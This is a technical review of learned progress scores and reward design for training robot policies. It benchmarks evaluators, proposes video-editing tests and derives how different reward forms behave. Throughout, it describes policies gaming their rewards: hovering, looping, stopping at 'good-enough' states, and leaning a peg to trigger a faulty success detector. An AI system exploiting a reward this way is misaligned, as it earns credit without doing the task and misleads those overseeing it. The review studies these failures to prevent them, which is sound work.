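| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.214 | 0.554 |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.459 | 0.235 | 0.509 |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.788 | 0.240 | 0.528 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.252 | 0.541 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.272 | 0.596 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.354 | 0.624 |
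| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.366 | 0.553 |

RoboReward has a higher VOC than VLAC-Cut, but VLAC-Cut is much better at detecting falls. Liang and colleagues compared all 153 pairs of specialised models, and in 52 of them the model with the higher VOC had the lower falling F1. VOC therefore gives some indication of a model's sensitivity to falls, but choosing by it would select the worse model of a pair about a third of the time. The two measures agree better among the general-purpose models, with a rank correlation of 0.71 compared with 0.38 for the specialised ones.

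The models make different errors in detecting falls. RoboReward grades whole episodes from 1 to 5, and when the researchers applied it to successively longer parts of a video, its score stayed the same in 73 per cent of the intervals. Its low falling F1 comes partly from this use, which it wasn't designed for. The scores of most specialised models fluctuate too much, and the median model predicts a fall in a quarter of the intervals in which the task state is rising. The general-purpose models rarely predict a fall when they score a whole video, and they detect between 7.5 and 24.4 per cent of real falls.

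Misplaced objects are particularly hard to detect. After a drop or a failed release, every general-purpose model predicts a decrease in progress clearly more often than it does overall. After a placement in the wrong location, no model predicts a decrease more than 4 percentage points above its overall rate. A wrong placement looks like progress unless it is checked against the instruction. In another video, a robot makes a watering motion without watering the plant, and six of the nine plotted models keep or raise their scores.

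The researchers also tested directly whether the scores follow elapsed time, using 131 attempts in which the task state fell at some point or ended short of completion. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the output correlated more closely with elapsed time than with the task state in most of these attempts. This was true of 75 per cent of attempts for Robometer and 39 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol. But the median difference between the two correlations was small, at most 0.05 for every evaluator.

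Hiding the result from the camera lowered Macro-F1 for 24 of 26 evaluators. When the view showed none of the task, six of the seven general-purpose models comparing two frames still reported progress in 55 to 99 per cent of the intervals. This is partly because the prompt told them to answer either "closer" or "further". When they scored all the frames instead, their scores stayed almost constant. That is a better response to missing evidence, although the benchmark counts it as an error.

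### Selecting and filtering whole attempts

The results are much better for judging finished attempts. Liang and colleagues took 28 tasks in which some attempts got further than others and checked whether the attempt with the highest final score was the most complete. This was true in 85 per cent of cases when GPT-6.1 Sol gave the scores and 75 per cent when Flora-Rewarder did, compared with 44 per cent for a random choice.

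The next table shows how well the final scores work as a filter. The second column gives the percentage of the top-scoring tenth of attempts that were complete successes. The last column gives the percentage of 34 failures from the Action–Effect and Semantic/Ordered Constraint suites that scored at least as high as the median complete success at the same task.

| Evaluator | Complete successes in the top tenth | Failures that scored like successes |
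|---|---|---|
| Robometer-4B | 100% | 9% |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 90% | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87% | 6% |
| VLAC-8B | 40% | 72% |
| Random selection | 47% | – |

RoboReward had the lowest falling F1 of the specialised models but worked well as a filter: 93 per cent of its top tenth were complete successes. VLAC-Cut had the highest falling F1 of that group but gave half of the 34 failures a score typical of success. Because a good falling F1 doesn't imply good filtering, or the reverse, an engineer has to test the ability that the application needs.

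Filtering recordings demands less of a progress score than training a policy on it, because the recordings already exist and can't change in response to the score. Zhang and colleagues also note that filtering and ranking can work with scores that have no absolute meaning. A policy in training learns to reach states that score well, and in a test called CriticHack this increased wrong-object failures as well as successes.

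### Editing successful videos

An engineer doesn't need a benchmark to find the worst faults. Editing a successful video creates a test with a known answer, because the correct score for each frame stays the same wherever the frame appears. For the peg recording, the edits could look like this:

| Edit | Correct response | What a wrong response suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the frame from step 80 for another 30 frames | the score stays at 0.8 | the model counts frames |
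| Play steps 51–80 forwards, then backwards, three times | the score returns to about 0.3 after each cycle | the model gives credit for movement |
| Play steps 51–80 backwards only | the score falls from 0.8 to about 0.3 | the model assumes that videos always advance |
| Shuffle the frames | each frame keeps its original score | the score depends on position in the clip |

Playing the segment forwards and then backwards is better than repeating it from the start, because a repeat makes the peg jump back to its starting position. A model's score might then change because of the jump rather than the loop.

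Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, used edits of this kind to test their own reward, DiTaR. DiTaR learns how the task-relevant parts of a scene normally change, and rewards a robot when its recent movement fits this pattern better than it did four steps earlier. They compared it with two rewards that also come from models that predict video. VIPER rewards frames to which its model assigns a high probability, and Diffusion Reward rewards frames for which its model's predictions are less uncertain. The table gives the change in average reward, first for 16 expert recordings from Bridge, a public collection of robot videos, and then for 16 other real-world recordings.

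| Edit | DiTaR | Diffusion Reward | VIPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward drift | −2.4%, −1.6% | −1.1%, +7.0% | −0.5%, +0.6% |
| Looped segment | −3.5%, −1.0% | −0.6%, +7.4% | −1.7%, +0.7% |
| Shuffled chunks | −16.8%, −9.2% | −0.7%, −2.5% | −6.0%, −11.8% |
| Duplicate frames | −21.1%, −26.4% | +0.9%, +6.8% | +7.0%, +5.3% |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone who wants to prevent stalling. Repeating frames in the video raised both rewards other than DiTaR's on both sets of recordings, probably because a still image is easy to predict, so a robot might get a higher reward by stopping. DiTaR's reward fell for every edit, but only by 1.0 to 3.5 per cent for loops and backward drift, which would be easy to miss in practice.

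Li and colleagues also tested ReWiND, a progress score in the usual sense. Shuffling chunks of video lowered its average by 15.9 per cent in simulation but raised it by 19.1 per cent on real recordings. Swapping frames only with near neighbours changed it by 0.2 per cent or less.

A progress score may be sound even if its average changes little when a video is edited. If a model scores each frame separately, shuffling the frames can't and shouldn't change the average. An engineer should therefore compare the original and edited curves frame by frame. Li and colleagues did a limited version of this by disturbing only the middle third of a video and checking where the reward dropped. In simulated videos with slightly displaced frames, the drop in DiTaR's reward identified the disturbed part with an AUROC of 0.95.

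Another test is to change something that should not affect the score, such as the camera angle. Turning the camera by 8 degrees changed ReWiND's reward by 55 per cent in simulation and 30 per cent on real videos, compared with 28.3 and 4.3 per cent for DiTaR. If a score is this sensitive to the camera, an accidental bump could change the reward enough to hide real progress.

### Scoring failed runs

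The engineer should also score some failures, because edited successes don't show how a score responds to a robot's own mistakes. *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (Kumar, Zamora and colleagues, 2022) gives an early example. Its method, GraphIRL, represents each frame by the positions of the objects and the distances between them. It learns to align videos of the same task and bases the reward on how far the current frame is from the typical final frame.

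The paper plots this reward for two successes and one failure on each of three tasks. In the failed attempt at reaching a target, the measured progress rises in nearly a straight line, as it would if it tracked only elapsed time. But the gripper did get closer to the target over time and stopped just short of it, and the final score was lower than in the successful attempts. Kumar and colleagues report that policies trained on this reward reached the target every time in simulation, so a rising curve on a failed run isn't enough reason to reject a score.

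The failed attempt at pushing a box is more informative. The box doesn't move towards the goal, and GraphIRL's score doesn't rise. Two other methods, which work directly from the images, still give the attempt credit for superficial progress.

The final score is therefore more useful than the shape of the curve. One failure per task can illustrate a problem but not show how common it is. With thirty or so failures, an engineer can calculate the share that score as high as a typical success, as Liang and colleagues did. The sample should include near misses and wrong placements, because an arm that never leaves its starting position is too easy to recognise as a failure.

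### Comparing moments with the same elapsed time

Failures often last longer than successes, so elapsed time can still help a model tell them apart. *Speak When You See It* (Chen, 2026) removes this clue by comparing moments with the same elapsed time. The paper is about AI assistants that use video from a head-mounted camera to decide whether a cooking step is finished or contains a mistake. It doesn't involve robots or progress scores, but the same test works for them.

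Each pair consists of two moments from the same recording, each the same length of time after the start of its cooking step. In one example, both moments come 20.5 seconds into a step, but the first step has just ended and the second has 87 seconds left. The model should assign a higher probability of completion to the first. A baseline that uses only elapsed time assigns both moments the same value, so it scores exactly 0.5 because ties count as half.

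Chen built 931 such pairs, some about completion and others about mistakes:

| Method | Completion pairs | Mistake pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Elapsed time and the step's usual duration | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B without extra training | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B trained with time-matched examples | 0.90–0.92 | 0.75–0.77 |

The untrained model barely beats a rule that uses the usual length of each step and ignores the video. A model trained on the benchmark's own questions without the matched examples scores at least 0.87 on completion, so the matching mainly helps with mistakes.

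Another experiment shows that a model can score well on an ordinary test without any visual information. Chen trained a model on black frames, leaving it only the instructions and time stamps. On 411 checks that weren't matched for time, it distinguished finished from unfinished steps with an AUROC of 0.920. On the matched completion pairs, it scored only 0.62 to 0.64.

Replacing the video is also a useful test. When Chen substituted another recording, of the same recipe where possible, but kept the instructions and timing, the share of correct steps that the properly trained model confirmed on time fell from 41.2 to 13.4 per cent. A model that relied only on elapsed time would have performed the same after the swap. Doubling or halving the time stamps hardly affected the properly trained model, but it lowered the black-frame model's AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.77.

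To build matched pairs for a robot, an engineer can take two recordings of the same task and find a time when one is ahead. For example, 50 steps into the peg task, the task state is 0.30 in the recording with the pause and 0.63 in the one without it. Both clips have to end at the moment being tested, because a model that receives the complete videos can infer from their lengths (100 and 80 steps) that the second is further along, without looking at the peg.

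With 100 independent pairs, random guessing scores 0.50 on average, with a standard error of 0.05, so a result of 0.55 is no evidence that the model uses the video. Pairs from the same few recordings aren't independent, so reaching the same certainty takes more of them.

### A checklist before training

The first two tests can rule out a score for any purpose. Most of the later tests only show whether it can serve as a reward or should be used just to filter finished recordings. The cut-offs are rules of thumb.

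1. Replace the frames with black images, and then with frames from an unrelated recording, without changing the length or the time stamps. If the score still climbs, stop using it altogether, because it isn't measuring the task.

2. Score at least 30 failures and compare their final scores with the median for successes. If a third or more reach the median, the score is unfit for either purpose. If fewer than a tenth do, it is good enough to filter recordings from the same tasks and cameras.

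3. Freeze a frame in the middle of a successful video. A score that keeps rising must not become a reward, since a policy could collect it by waiting. It can still filter recordings if it passed the second test and the recordings are of similar length.

4. Play a segment forwards and backwards several times. If the score ends each cycle higher than it started, limit it to filtering. The same applies if it doesn't fall while the segment runs backwards.

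5. Compare at least 100 pairs of moments matched for elapsed time. A result below about 0.6 rules out use as a reward. Filtering remains possible, because final scores can be reliable even when the scores along the way are not.

6. Collect real examples of each setback that the policy could cause, such as drops, wrong placements and undone work. For each kind, compare how often the score falls with how often it falls during normal progress. If there is little difference for a setback that matters, use the score only as a filter. An overall average isn't enough, because drops are common and can hide a complete failure to notice wrong placements.

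7. Move the camera slightly, change the lighting, and pair the video with an instruction for a different task. If the camera or lighting changes the score a lot, use it only under the conditions tested. If the wrong instruction makes no difference, use it only for a single task whose goal never changes.

8. Calculate VOC on clean demonstrations last. A low value is a reason to inspect the model and the recordings before going any further. A high value doesn't make up for failing any of the other tests.

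## Turning a progress score into a reward without paying for stalling or loops

A progress score can pass all of these tests and still train a policy that never finishes the task. The engineer also has to choose how each reward depends on the score. The reward at each step could be the score itself, any increase in it, or any change in it, including decreases. Another option is potential-based shaping, which FLORA uses. These choices favour different behaviour even when the score is perfect.

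The differences are easy to calculate for the peg held above the hole. Its score Φ is correctly 0.8, and γ is 0.99. The robot can hover there forever or insert the peg, which raises the score to 1. Insertion takes one step unless stated otherwise.

### Paying the score at every step

The simplest rule sets the reward at each step to the score of the state the robot reaches. PROGRESSOR's reward works this way, apart from its penalty for uncertainty. If the episode ends on success, hovering gives a total reward of 80, as in the first peg example, while inserting the peg in one step gives 1.

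Success ends the episode, so the rewards stop. A slow insertion also gets a higher return than a fast one, with an insertion that takes the demonstrator's twenty steps returning about 16. Lowering the discount factor γ isn't a practical fix, because hovering has a higher return than a one-step insertion whenever γ is above 0.2.

A bonus for success can reverse the result, but here it would have to exceed 79. In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes the same difficulty with a robot footballer that gets a small reward for getting the ball. The robot can collect more reward by touching the ball repeatedly than by trying to score, so it appears to vibrate. Parr notes that such rewards are hard to balance against each other.

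### Paying only for increases

An engineer could prevent hovering by rewarding only increases in the progress score. The robot then gets Φ(next) − Φ(now) when the score rises and 0 when it falls or stays level, so hovering earns nothing. But the robot can now earn reward by looping, because it loses nothing when it undoes progress and is rewarded again each time it repeats it.

Suppose the robot carries the peg away from the hole until the score falls to 0.5, then back until it reaches 0.8, and that this cycle takes 20 steps. Each cycle earns 0.3, so ten cycles earn 3.0 in 200 steps, while completing the whole task once, from a score of 0 to 1, earns 1.0. Even with only 20 steps left in the episode, another cycle earns 0.3, while inserting the peg at the demonstrator's pace earns 0.2.

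Even with discounting, looping can earn a higher return than finishing the task. With γ = 0.99, cycling endlessly from a score of 0.5 returns about 1.6 if the score rises for half of each cycle, while finishing from there returns at most 0.5.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known early case of looping, in an agent trained to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away from it. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

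Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account and reduces the problem to a short line of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If every step towards the goal gives an extra 3, a step forwards and a step back give 2 − 1 = 1 in total. After 200 steps of going back and forth, the agent has collected as much reward as the goal gives, and without discounting it can continue indefinitely. If every step away from the goal also gives an extra −3, the same round trip gives −2, as it did without the extra rewards.

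Rewarding only increases in the score also rewards noise, and real progress models fluctuate enough for this to matter. Suppose a robot stands still at a true score of 0.8, and each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The upward jumps then add about 0.011 to the reward per step on average, or 2.3 over 200 steps, more than twice the reward for completing the task.

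An engineer can avoid rewarding stalling or loops by giving a reward only when the progress score exceeds its highest value so far in the episode. But if the robot drops the peg, it gets no reward for picking it up again until the score passes that earlier maximum. The policy also needs the maximum as an input, because the same movement can bring a reward in one episode and none in another, depending on the maximum already reached.

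### Paying every change

The reward for each step is the change in the progress score, Φ(next) − Φ(now), whether positive or negative. A robot gains nothing by going round in a circle, because the falls in its score cancel the rises. TimeRewarder's reward is close to this, since it estimates the signed distance between successive frames.

The return from a state s₀ is

G = [Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

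Every score after Φ(s₀) appears twice, once when the robot arrives in the state and once when it leaves. Φ(s₁) has a weight of 1 on arrival and −γ on departure, which leaves 1 − γ. Φ(s₂) has weights of γ and −γ², which leaves γ(1 − γ). Collecting the terms gives

G = −Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γ^(t−1) Φ(s_t)

where the sum starts at t = 1. The weights (1 − γ)γ^(t−1) add up to 1, so the return is a weighted average of all future scores, minus the present score.

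Hovering averages 0.8, so its return is 0. Cycling between 0.5 and 0.8 gives a lower average, so its return is negative. Inserting the peg returns 0.2, the single reward for moving from 0.8 to 1. The formula gives the same answer if we count a finished task as staying at 1 forever. No behaviour can return more than 0.2, since no score is higher than 1.

### The "semantic trap" in Robo-Dopamine

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to this reward in *Robo-Dopamine*. Their model compares two moments of a task, using images from several cameras and pictures of the start and the goal. It predicts what share of the remaining progress the robot has made between them or, as a negative number, what share of its earlier progress it has lost. From a score of 0.8, a prediction of 0.5 raises the score to 0.9, and −0.5 lowers it to 0.4.

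Keyframes divide each training recording into segments that each cover an equal share of the progress scale, and elapsed time determines the labels within a segment. About 5 per cent of the training pairs show almost no change and are labelled 0, which teaches the model that standing still isn't progress. The final score averages three estimates, one based on the previous moment, one on the start and one on the goal. An optional check makes the score change less when the estimates from the start and the goal disagree, as they tend to in unfamiliar states.

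Tan and colleagues derive the formula above and conclude that rewarding every change in the score creates a "semantic trap", in which the robot moves quickly to a high-scoring state and stays there instead of completing the task. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow for the peg, because inserting it earns a return of 0.2 and hovering earns 0.

Part of the confusion may come from the end of the episode. For an episode of T steps, the derivation also contains the term γ^(T−1)Φ(s_T), which approaches zero as T grows. If success ends the episode after one step, this term is 1 and provides all the credit for finishing. Leaving it out would make the return for insertion about −0.8, and hovering would seem better. This would amount to giving the score as a reward at every step and ending those rewards on success.

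The trap is real when an attempt can fail. Suppose that an attempt succeeds with probability p, and that a failure knocks the peg out of reach and leaves the score at 0.1 for good. Success earns 0.2 and failure costs 0.7, so the attempt is worth making only if

0.2p − 0.7(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be above 0.7/0.9, or about 78 per cent. A robot that succeeds 60 per cent of the time does better by hovering. If the only reward were 1 for success, any chance of success would justify an attempt, because hovering would never earn anything.

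The required probability of success is (c − f)/(1 − f), where c is the present score and f is the score after failure. With f = 0.1, a robot at 0.5 needs a 44 per cent chance of success, while a robot at 0.95 needs 94 per cent. The reward therefore discourages risk most strongly near the end of the task. In insertion, this is also where contact makes mistakes likely. An untrained policy may never make enough attempts to become reliable.

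The required chance of success is lower if the robot can recover. If it can bring the peg back above the hole in 70 steps, regaining 0.01 at each step, an attempt is worth making when its chance of success is above about 50 per cent.

This caution arises because the reward treats partial progress as valuable in itself. That may be right for clearing a table, where eight cleared dishes out of ten are useful, but in peg insertion, a peg still in the air is worth nothing. Removing discounting doesn't help. With γ = 1, the return is the final score minus the initial one, and the threshold is still 78 per cent.

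The paper's experiment is consistent with this account. On three tasks with a real robot, average success fell from 85.0 per cent with the full system to 41.3 per cent without its policy-invariant shaping, the largest loss from removing any component. Tan and colleagues report that without the shaping, the robot learned to reach "good-enough" states and stopped there. When the progress model was not adapted to the new task, success was 63.2 per cent.

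The result is strong evidence that the form of the reward matters, but not of why. The reward that the paper criticises lacks two things that its replacement has, the factor γ and a reward for success. Adding a success reward of 1 to the plain changes in progress would alone lower the peg robot's threshold from 78 to 37 per cent. An experiment that restored only the success reward would show how much of the loss came from leaving it out.

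### Potential-based shaping

Robo-Dopamine's replacement for the plain changes combines a reward for success with potential-based shaping:

reward = (1 on success, otherwise 0) + γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding γΦ(next) − Φ(now) to any task reward leaves the best policies unchanged, for any function Φ of the state. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, an added reward of any other form changes the best policy in some environments.

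Klassen gives a short proof. Let Q\*(s, a) be the largest expected return available after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation

Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

where r is the task reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

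This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of actions doesn't change. The same identity holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

In the peg example, hovering now costs 0.8 − 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.008 per step, for a return of −0.8. A failed attempt that leaves the score at 0.1 also returns −0.8, since the robot loses about 0.7 at once and another 0.1 in small payments afterwards. A successful insertion returns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if the potential counts as 0 once the episode has ended. An attempt with success probability p is therefore worth

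0.2p − 0.8(1 − p) = p − 0.8

This is better than hovering for any p above 0, so the 78 per cent threshold no longer applies, even though the shaping term differs from the plain change in progress score by at most 0.01 at each step.

Because Φ can be any function of the state, this protection also covers a badly learned score. If time labels raise the score of a state in which a demonstrator paused, the robot gains the extra score when it enters that state and loses it afterwards. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that starts with Φ as its initial estimate of value makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping reward. A good score therefore gives the learner better initial estimates, while errors from a bad score have to be corrected through practice.

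The best choice for the potential Φ is the optimal value V\*. Klassen points out that this choice makes the optimal value under the shaped reward zero in every state, which leaves very little to learn. RynnValue's score, the negative of the predicted time left, is therefore a natural potential for a task with a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, provided the robot works at about the demonstrator's pace. A potential can also be based on stages, as in one of the original tests, where an agent had to collect numbered flags in order and the potential depended on how many it had collected.

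Some learned scores depend on history as well as the present state. For example, one of the three estimates in Robo-Dopamine's score adds up changes since the start. The shaping rewards still cancel along any sequence of scores, so they don't change the ranking of total returns if the initial score is fixed. But the reward may be inconsistent for a learner that receives only the current images, since the same movement can produce different rewards.

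### Slow progress and small rewards

Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged can still give unhelpful guidance along the way. At a score of 0.8 with γ = 0.99, the robot has to gain more than about 0.008 in a step to get a positive shaping reward. Moving at the demonstrator's pace of 0.01 per step gives 0.0019. A robot that inserts the peg correctly at half that speed gets −0.003 at every step. Hovering gives −0.008, so the rewards still rank the actions correctly, but someone reading the reward curve would think the insertion was failing.

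Raising γ to 0.999 makes the slow insertion's reward positive. Subtracting 1 from the score before using it as the potential also does this, by adding 1 − γ, or 0.01, to the reward at each ordinary step. With this subtraction, the slow insertion earns about 0.007 per step and hovering earns 0.002. The best policy stays the same because this kind of shaping preserves it for any potential function.

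In FLORA, Xu and colleagues address the problem while learning the score. One criterion for choosing a reward program is the share of steps for which γΦ(next) − Φ(now) is at least 0. This favours scores that give a demonstrator's movements a positive reward, but it also penalises accurate scores when the recordings contain pauses or necessary retreats.

Experiments suggest that shaping mainly reduces the practice needed to learn a task, by an amount that varies greatly. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compares rewarding a simulated humanoid robot for the value of Φ with rewarding it for improvement in Φ, which is shaping. The robot learned only slightly faster with shaping, but its learning was less sensitive to the size of the reward. In Robo-Dopamine's simulated tasks, final success was 81.0 per cent with the shaped reward and 79.9 per cent with the success signal alone. Reaching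 80 per cent of that final level took 395 attempts with shaping and 560 without it.

Shaping can save more training time on real robots. FLORA's policy inserted a peg in 20 of 20 trials after 20 minutes of training. With only a success signal, the same learning algorithm succeeded in none after 20 minutes and 8 after an hour. Robo-Dopamine's policies succeeded in 95.2 per cent of trials on eight real tasks, compared with 68.0 per cent for policies trained on the success signal. The learning methods also differed, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of shaping alone.

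### What happens when an episode ends

The cancellation of the shaping rewards depends on the last state. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that for an episode of N steps

shaped return = task return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The initial potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the robot does, but the final potential Φ(s_N) depends on the robot's actions, so it can change which policy is best.

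In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between two states that both end the episode. The first gives a task reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. If the agent starts from a state with a potential of 0, its return is 1,000γ for entering the first state and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. The first state has the higher return whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, even though it gives no task reward.

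Setting the potential to 0 in the state where an episode stops fixes this. That state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Setting only the last shaping reward to 0 isn't enough, because the difference in potential can arise one step earlier.

This condition also applies to time limits and safety stops. Suppose one step remains before a time limit and the robot is holding the peg at a progress score of 0.8. If the final potential has its usual value, keeping the peg there gives a reward of about −0.01, success gives 1.19 and failure gives −0.70. A last attempt is then worth making only if its chance of success is above about 37 per cent. If the final potential is 0, an attempt with any chance of success is worth making.

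Robo-Dopamine's proof assumes that the episode goes on forever, so that the final potential goes to zero. The proof therefore doesn't cover an episode that stops after a few hundred steps. If episodes can end only in success, a potential of about 1 left at the end just adds to the success reward. This leftover potential becomes a problem when episodes can also end in failure or run out of time.

If the potential is set to 0 at a time limit, a robot that is still hovering gets a reward of −0.8 on its last step. This penalty appears random if the policy's input doesn't include how much time is left. The alternative is to treat the time limit as an interruption and add the learner's estimate of the value of continuing. The potential should then keep its usual value, because the estimate already includes the matching −Φ.

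Some researchers want the final potential to count, so that a robot keeps credit for partial work. Xu and colleagues describe "potential collapse", in which a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment gets almost the same return as one that never grasped it. FLORA therefore records the highest milestone reached so far and adds a second potential, Ψ, that depends on this record. A late drop lowers the first potential, Φ, but leaves Ψ high.

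FLORA's proof that the best policy stays unchanged covers only episodes that never end. If an episode ends, an engineer has to choose between keeping that guarantee and keeping the extra credit in the total return that separates a late drop from no grasp at all. That credit is γ^N Ψ, part of the final potential that Grześ sets to 0 to preserve the guarantee. The milestones may still help a learner by giving it credit earlier.

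*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) explicitly sets how much credit progress earns when training language-model agents on long computer tasks, such as rebuilding a damaged sales database. A program scores progress by comparing the agent's files with a known correct answer, so the score doesn't depend on time labels. An attempt earns 1 if it passes the final test, plus 0.25 times its final score.

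The reason is their training method, which compares a group of attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds 5 per cent of the time, all the attempts fail in 66 per cent of groups of eight. If only passing is rewarded, the attempts in those groups get identical rewards and the agent learns nothing from them. Setting the final potential to 0 would leave the same problem, because shaping would add the same total to each attempt.

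With a weight of 0.25, a passing attempt receives 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25. In the peg example, this rule would make an attempt worthwhile if its chance of success were above about 14 per cent. The rule is a reasonable compromise when failures would otherwise provide no signal, but it can change which policy is optimal. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the preference for completion can reverse when outcomes are uncertain.

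Termination rules also matter if the robot receives the score as its reward at every step. If the episode continues for a fixed time and a finished task keeps earning 1 per step, insertion is worth 100 over an unlimited period and hovering is worth 80. The threshold for a risky attempt is then 78 per cent, the same as when every change in the score is rewarded.

A reward of Φ(next) − 1, with the episode ending on success, gives the same threshold, since hovering now returns −20 and inserting returns 0. But if a drop also ends the episode, the robot's best option is to drop the peg. Dropping it immediately returns −0.9, whereas inserting it at the demonstrator's pace returns about −1.8 over twenty steps. The same problem arises with the negative rewards that ranking methods can learn.

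### Deciding whether the task is finished

Shaping preserves the goal set by the task reward, even if that reward is wrong. Ng and colleagues' theorem assumes a reward that already defines the goal, so a person or a system still has to recognise success. Robo-Dopamine uses its own progress model for this, and declares success when the score reaches 0.95 so that the robot can practise without constant human supervision.

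Errors in the score can then change which policy is best. Suppose that a peg leaning on the rim of the hole scores 0.96, which is high enough for the success reward, and that the robot can always place it there but succeeds at a real insertion only 60 per cent of the time. The robot receives the success reward every time it leans the peg, so leaning has the higher return than trying to insert it, and potential-based shaping preserves that preference.

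The same mistake would do less harm if a separate detector decided success. A high score for the leaning peg would still attract the robot to the rim, but the robot would earn no success reward there and would later lose the extra shaping reward. *TEV* shares no code between its progress scorer and its final test, so that a fault in one doesn't carry over to the other.

Robo-Dopamine's model is fairly good at judging finished attempts. It correctly sorted 92.8 per cent of 180 real attempts into successes, partial successes and failures, using a rule that considers both the final score and the last third of the attempt. Checking only whether the score exceeds 0.95 at any single moment is a weaker test.

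An engineer could measure a peg's insertion depth with a sensor. For tasks without a simple measurement, the robot could release the object and wait a few seconds before a separate classifier examines the result. If success has to be judged from the progress score, people should regularly check a sample of the declared successes. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 might reject the leaning peg, but it could also leave real successes unrewarded, and it wouldn't help with a wrong state that scores 1.

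### Reward forms compared

The table assumes an accurate score, γ = 0.99 and a robot holding the peg above the hole at a score of 0.8. A failed attempt permanently leaves the score at 0.1. Each percentage is the chance of success above which a one-step attempt beats hovering.

| Reward at each step | Termination rule | Behaviour favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Φ(next) | ends on success | hovering |
| Φ(next) | runs for a fixed time, even after success | inserting above 78%, otherwise hovering |
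| Φ(next) − 1 | ends on success only | inserting above 78%, otherwise hovering |
| Φ(next) − 1 | ends on success or a drop | dropping the peg, if insertion takes twenty steps |
| Increases in Φ only | ends on success or at a time limit | looping |
| Φ(next) − Φ(now) | any of these rules | inserting above 78%, otherwise hovering |
| Φ(next) − Φ(now), plus 1 for success | ends on success | inserting above 37%, otherwise hovering |
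| γΦ(next) − Φ(now), plus 1 for success | ends on success, failure or a time limit, with a final potential of 0 | inserting at any chance of success |
| γΦ(next) − Φ(now), plus 1 for success | ends at a time limit, with the final potential kept | on the last step, inserting above 37%, otherwise holding still |
| γΦ(next) − Φ(now), plus 1 when an inaccurate Φ reaches 0.95 | ends when Φ reaches 0.95, with a final potential of 0 | reaching whichever state most reliably scores 0.95, finished or not |

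## Training a policy on the reward and watching for superficial progress

During training, a policy soon reaches states that no demonstration contains, where a progress score can be badly wrong. Training also makes such errors more common, because the policy repeats whatever earned a high reward. Suppose a score is correct on average in unfamiliar states, but each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If an engineer tests 30 states with a true progress of 0.2, the highest score will be about 0.40. A policy that tries 10,000 such states will find one that scores about 0.59, and it may then be able to return to that state in every episode.

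Rare mistakes are also easy to miss. A mistake that the initial policy makes once in 1,000 attempts has a 3 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 30, but if it receives a high reward, training can turn it into the policy's usual behaviour.

Yang and colleagues show the problem in a simulated maze with two walls. They trained Rank2Reward's ranking network on 20 demonstrations and plotted its score for every position. The network gave high scores to areas the demonstrators had never entered, so moving towards higher scores didn't necessarily lead to the goal.

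### Lowering the score in unfamiliar states

Rank2Reward deals with this by combining the ranking with a classifier that compares the policy's frames with the demonstrator's:

1. Train the ranking network on the demonstrations and leave it unchanged from then on. It gives each state s a probability p(s) of ranking above the first frame.
2. Let the policy practise, and store the frames.
3. Train the classifier to estimate D(s), the probability that a frame comes from a demonstration and not from the policy.
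4. Update the policy on the combined reward, then return to step 2.

The combined reward is the logarithm of the product p(s) × (D(s)/(1 − D(s)))^α, where α sets the strength of the guard:

log p(s) + α log(D(s)/(1 − D(s)))

The ratio D/(1 − D) estimates how much more often the demonstrator visits a state than the policy does. With α = 1, a familiar state with p = 0.6 and D = 0.5 gets a reward of −0.51. An unfamiliar state with p = 0.99 and D = 0.1 gets −2.21, so the policy no longer learns to seek it out despite its high ranking. The classifier has to keep training because the policy keeps moving to new states. In the maze, the classifier first favoured most of the right-hand half and only later separated the demonstrated route from the rest.

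On four simulated tasks, Rank2Reward clearly beat alternatives including a policy trained on the ranking alone. However, its classifier is sensitive to background changes. If a lamp is on during practice but was off during the demonstrations, the classifier can tell the two sets of frames apart by their lighting and penalise the robot whatever it does.

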